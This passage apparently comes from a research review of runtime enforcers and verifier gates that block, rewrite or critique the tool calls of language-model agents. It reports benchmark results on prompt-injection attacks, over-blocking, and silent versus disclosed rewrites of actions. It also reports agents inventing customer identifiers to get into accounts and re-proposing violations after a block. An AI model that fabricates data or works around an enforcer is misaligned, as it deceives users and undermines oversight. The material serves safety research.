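| Chance that the first proposal is a violation | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the second is, if the first was executed | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that the second is, if the enforcer blocked the first | 0% | 50% |
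| Average number of compliant actions blocked to rule out violations | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Without an enforcer, the two systems produce identical records, so an operator can't use those records or the judge's scores to tell which system they have. An operator who tolerates no violations has to block the first action in both. System A then does nothing harmful, like an assistant that gives up after a refused payment. System B may propose a new violation, which the enforcer would also have to block.

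The agent's response also matters if the operator accepts some risk. Suppose an action is a violation with probability p, an executed violation costs λ, and blocking a compliant action costs w. Ray's rule is to block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the amount by which a block raises the expected cost of the rest of the run. With λ = 10, w = 1 and p = 0.2, the left side is 1.2. The enforcer should block if the agent then gives up harmlessly (Γ = 0), but not if a block tends to cause later trouble with an expected cost of 1.5.

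Keeping a record of what it has already blocked also helps the enforcer. Ray calculated the lowest possible cost in a small model where the agent may retry and the permitted risk is 5%. The cost was 0.551 for an enforcer that used the whole history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

### The reruns of 949 episodes

Measuring these effects requires rerunning the agent with the enforcer in place. Ray tested two judges of different sizes as gates on AgentDojo, running a 7-billion-parameter agent for 949 episodes in each condition.

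| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge nearly eliminated the attacks, largely by blocking most of the agent's actions. If each attack depended on one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would cut the attack rate to about 1%. The larger judge interfered little with the user's task, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

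Ray also compared the outcome of each of 389 tasks with and without the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later. Random variation would also make some attacks succeed in one run and fail in the other, so this inference requires the runs to be otherwise repeatable.

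### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, examined what happens to customer-service tasks when a verifier rejects the agent's calls. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 2,970 episodes of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In the guarded versions, the same model served as the planner, the actor that proposed the calls, and the verifier. One version of the verifier had the company's policy in its instructions, and the other had only general criteria.

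When the verifier rejected a call, the actor received its criticism and tried again. After three rejections in a row, the system executed the last proposal anyway, so even violations that the verifier recognised could go through.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on retail tasks, but safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting, where it was 5.3%. The table compares the agent without a verifier to the agent with a verifier that had the policy.

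| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and it never fell when Sah and colleagues added one. The results therefore don't show that blocking stopped the agent from completing tasks within the rules. The measurable downside was more computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

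#### Why so few tasks recovered

The paper reports that GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks after an intervention and almost none of the retail tasks. The airline rate is only slightly below the model's 23.3% success rate across all airline tasks. The retail rate counts only rejections on safety grounds, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of these. Across all guarded episodes, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. The success rate was 7.7% in episodes with both, although harder tasks may produce more rejections and more errors.

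Most violations came from invented data. In one retail task, the simulated customer didn't want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. An audit found made-up identifiers or similar faults in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

About 72 of GPT-OSS-20B's 345 retail episodes with the policy-aware verifier succeeded but included a violation, which is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%. Three rejections in a row occurred in only 28 episodes in the whole study, and only one of those succeeded. The verifier must therefore have approved most of the violations that the audit later found, and the interception rate presumably uses a narrower definition of a violation. Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier in a call appeared in an earlier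 tool result. Ordinary software can do this without relying on the verifier to detect a fictitious name.

In the 28 episodes with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the actor kept making the same mistake, so more retries would probably not have helped.

#### How far the result generalises

The two models have 9 and 20 billion parameters, and each had to verify its own proposals. By contrast, the larger models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 completed more than 70% of retail tasks within the rules when run with Agent-C. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but add that it rests on this single study and needs independent replication. The study is good evidence that catching violations doesn't make a weak agent competent, but it provides little evidence about how often a strong agent recovers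 from a correct block.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking can help an agent finish its task. They used the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where the tools execute any well-formed call even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. One example is a cancelled booking that should have stayed active. The agent therefore gets no signal that something needs repair.

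Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic gates. Before a call could change the database, the gates read the current records and checked the call against rules about cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and reading a record before changing it. If a gate rejected the call, the agent received the reason and could plan again. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

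The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate intervened:

| Tasks | Number | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate rejected at least one call | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| No gate rejected a call | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The first group accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 percentage points. The change in the second group could be chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Configurations with the gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, while those without them solved it at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking record, so the customer's false information doesn't affect its decision. The correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that gives up after the block still succeeds. A task that requires a different, permitted change is harder. In another task, the agent repeatedly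 received the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

Gates of this kind raise task success only when the agent is prone to break a rule, the tool would let the forbidden call through, software can detect the violation from the call and the current records, and the violation would make the task fail. In τ²-Bench's retail domain, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, so gates had little left to prevent. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference within the margin of error.

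A gate that wrongly rejects actions can do harm. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain, although removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points.

The gates were written for the same tasks used to test them, and only the final state of the database was scored. A run could therefore count as a success despite a violation that did not affect that state. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

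### Does it help to tell the agent why?

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* blocked the call and returned an explanation for the rejection, so part of the recovery may have come from the explanation. *ToolSafe* tested the effect of the explanation separately. Agents that received the guard's full analysis did better on safety and task completion than agents that received only its safety rating.

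*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no guard. In the second, it could ask a model to predict the consequences of an action, but could ignore the answer. In the third, a gate used the predictions to block actions and return them to the agent for revision. The table gives the safety score, then the task completion score, each out of 100, on a set of office-style digital tasks.

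| Agent | No guard | Optional advice | Block and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents, while optional advice lowered it for two. The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of runs. Blocking also lowered task completion for three agents and used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a guard. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents.

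Zhao and colleagues then replaced the gate's feedback to Qwen with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions completely, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. These results suggest that much of the safety gain comes from interrupting the agent, while an accurate explanation mainly helps it finish its task.

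*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate called JevAct that also returns targeted feedback. Before a tool call changes any data, ordinary code checks the facts in the tool records, and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If either finds a problem, JevAct discards the proposal and shows the agent the reason during its next attempt only. After two revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked, so JevAct can't guarantee that every action follows the policy either.

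To find out whether the gate's judgment mattered, the researchers also tested a placebo that sent every such call back once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. They measured the share of airline tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs. For GPT-4.1, this was 26% without a gate, 28% with the placebo and 40% with JevAct. For gpt-oss-120b, the placebo raised it from 32% to 42%, as much as JevAct did. One agent needed to know what was wrong, while the other apparently needed only a second attempt. (The placebo changed both the choice of calls and the feedback, so the test doesn't isolate the explanation.)

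On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early and lists the troubleshooting steps the agent hasn't tried. This resembles Soteria's monitor, whose agent can see the remaining steps of its plan after a block. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. Feedback can help only if the customer cooperates with the next step, so results from a single simulated customer are weak evidence of how well it would work with real ones.

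### Silent and disclosed rewrites

An enforcer that changes an action also has to decide what the agent will find in its history. Suppose the agent proposes `pay(Ana, 60)` and the enforcer reduces the payment to 40 because of the cap. There are three possible records:

| Record in the agent's history | Correct about the payment? | Correct about the agent's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(Ana, 60)`, success | No | Yes |
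| `pay(Ana, 40)`, success | Yes | No |
| `pay(Ana, 60)`, with a notice that the enforcer paid 40 because of the cap | Yes | Yes |

If the agent sees the first record, it may tell Ana that she has received 60. The second record shows the right amount but not that 20 is missing, so the agent may treat the smaller payment as its own decision. Only the third record lets the agent arrange the remaining 20 or ask the user.

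*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "Modify" operation that returns the changed action to the agent as if it had been the original. Actions can also be changed by accident, for example when software between the agent and the tool misreads quotation marks in a command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) calls such a change silent if the tool's result contains no error message. Later calls build on that result, so the final answer can be wrong even if every later call runs as written. The paper's remedy, INTACT, refuses any call that it can't deliver unchanged.

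Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured what false records do to an agent. They didn't test an enforcer, but they created the same mismatch. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, they froze a run just after the agent had changed a database. They then kept or undid the change, and made the tool's message report either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there and completed the following shares of tasks:

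| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| The change is not in the database | 28.5% | 45.4% |

An enforcer that drops a call and returns a success message produces the worst result in the table (bottom-left cell). An accurate error message would raise the result by 17 points (bottom-right cell). Reporting a failure when the action succeeded also causes harm. In tasks where the change added a new database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. If an enforcer pays 40 and reports only an error, the agent may similarly try to pay again.

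The pattern held clearly for six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. The wording of the messages may explain part of it, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the tool's usual reply.

A second experiment tested disclosure more directly, using cases where the agent had saved a wrong value that was still in the database. The next model got 66% of the remaining items right after a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note that contained no information. When Pakhomov and colleagues altered the history to make it appear that the agent had saved the correct value itself, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The note and the altered history differed in more than honesty, because the note also came from the user's side of the conversation and made it clear that work remained.

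These experiments are evidence against the first kind of record. They don't show whether the second is worse than the third, because neither combined a correct database with a false account of who chose the action. No published study seems to compare silent and disclosed rewriting by an enforcer on the same tasks.

Some silent edits are probably harmless. The Five-Plane architecture's example replaces a sensitive identifier with a token, and FORGE adds credentials that the agent never sees. In both cases, the agent's later decisions don't depend on the hidden value. A changed amount, recipient or date is different, because the agent may repeat it to the user or base the next payment on it.
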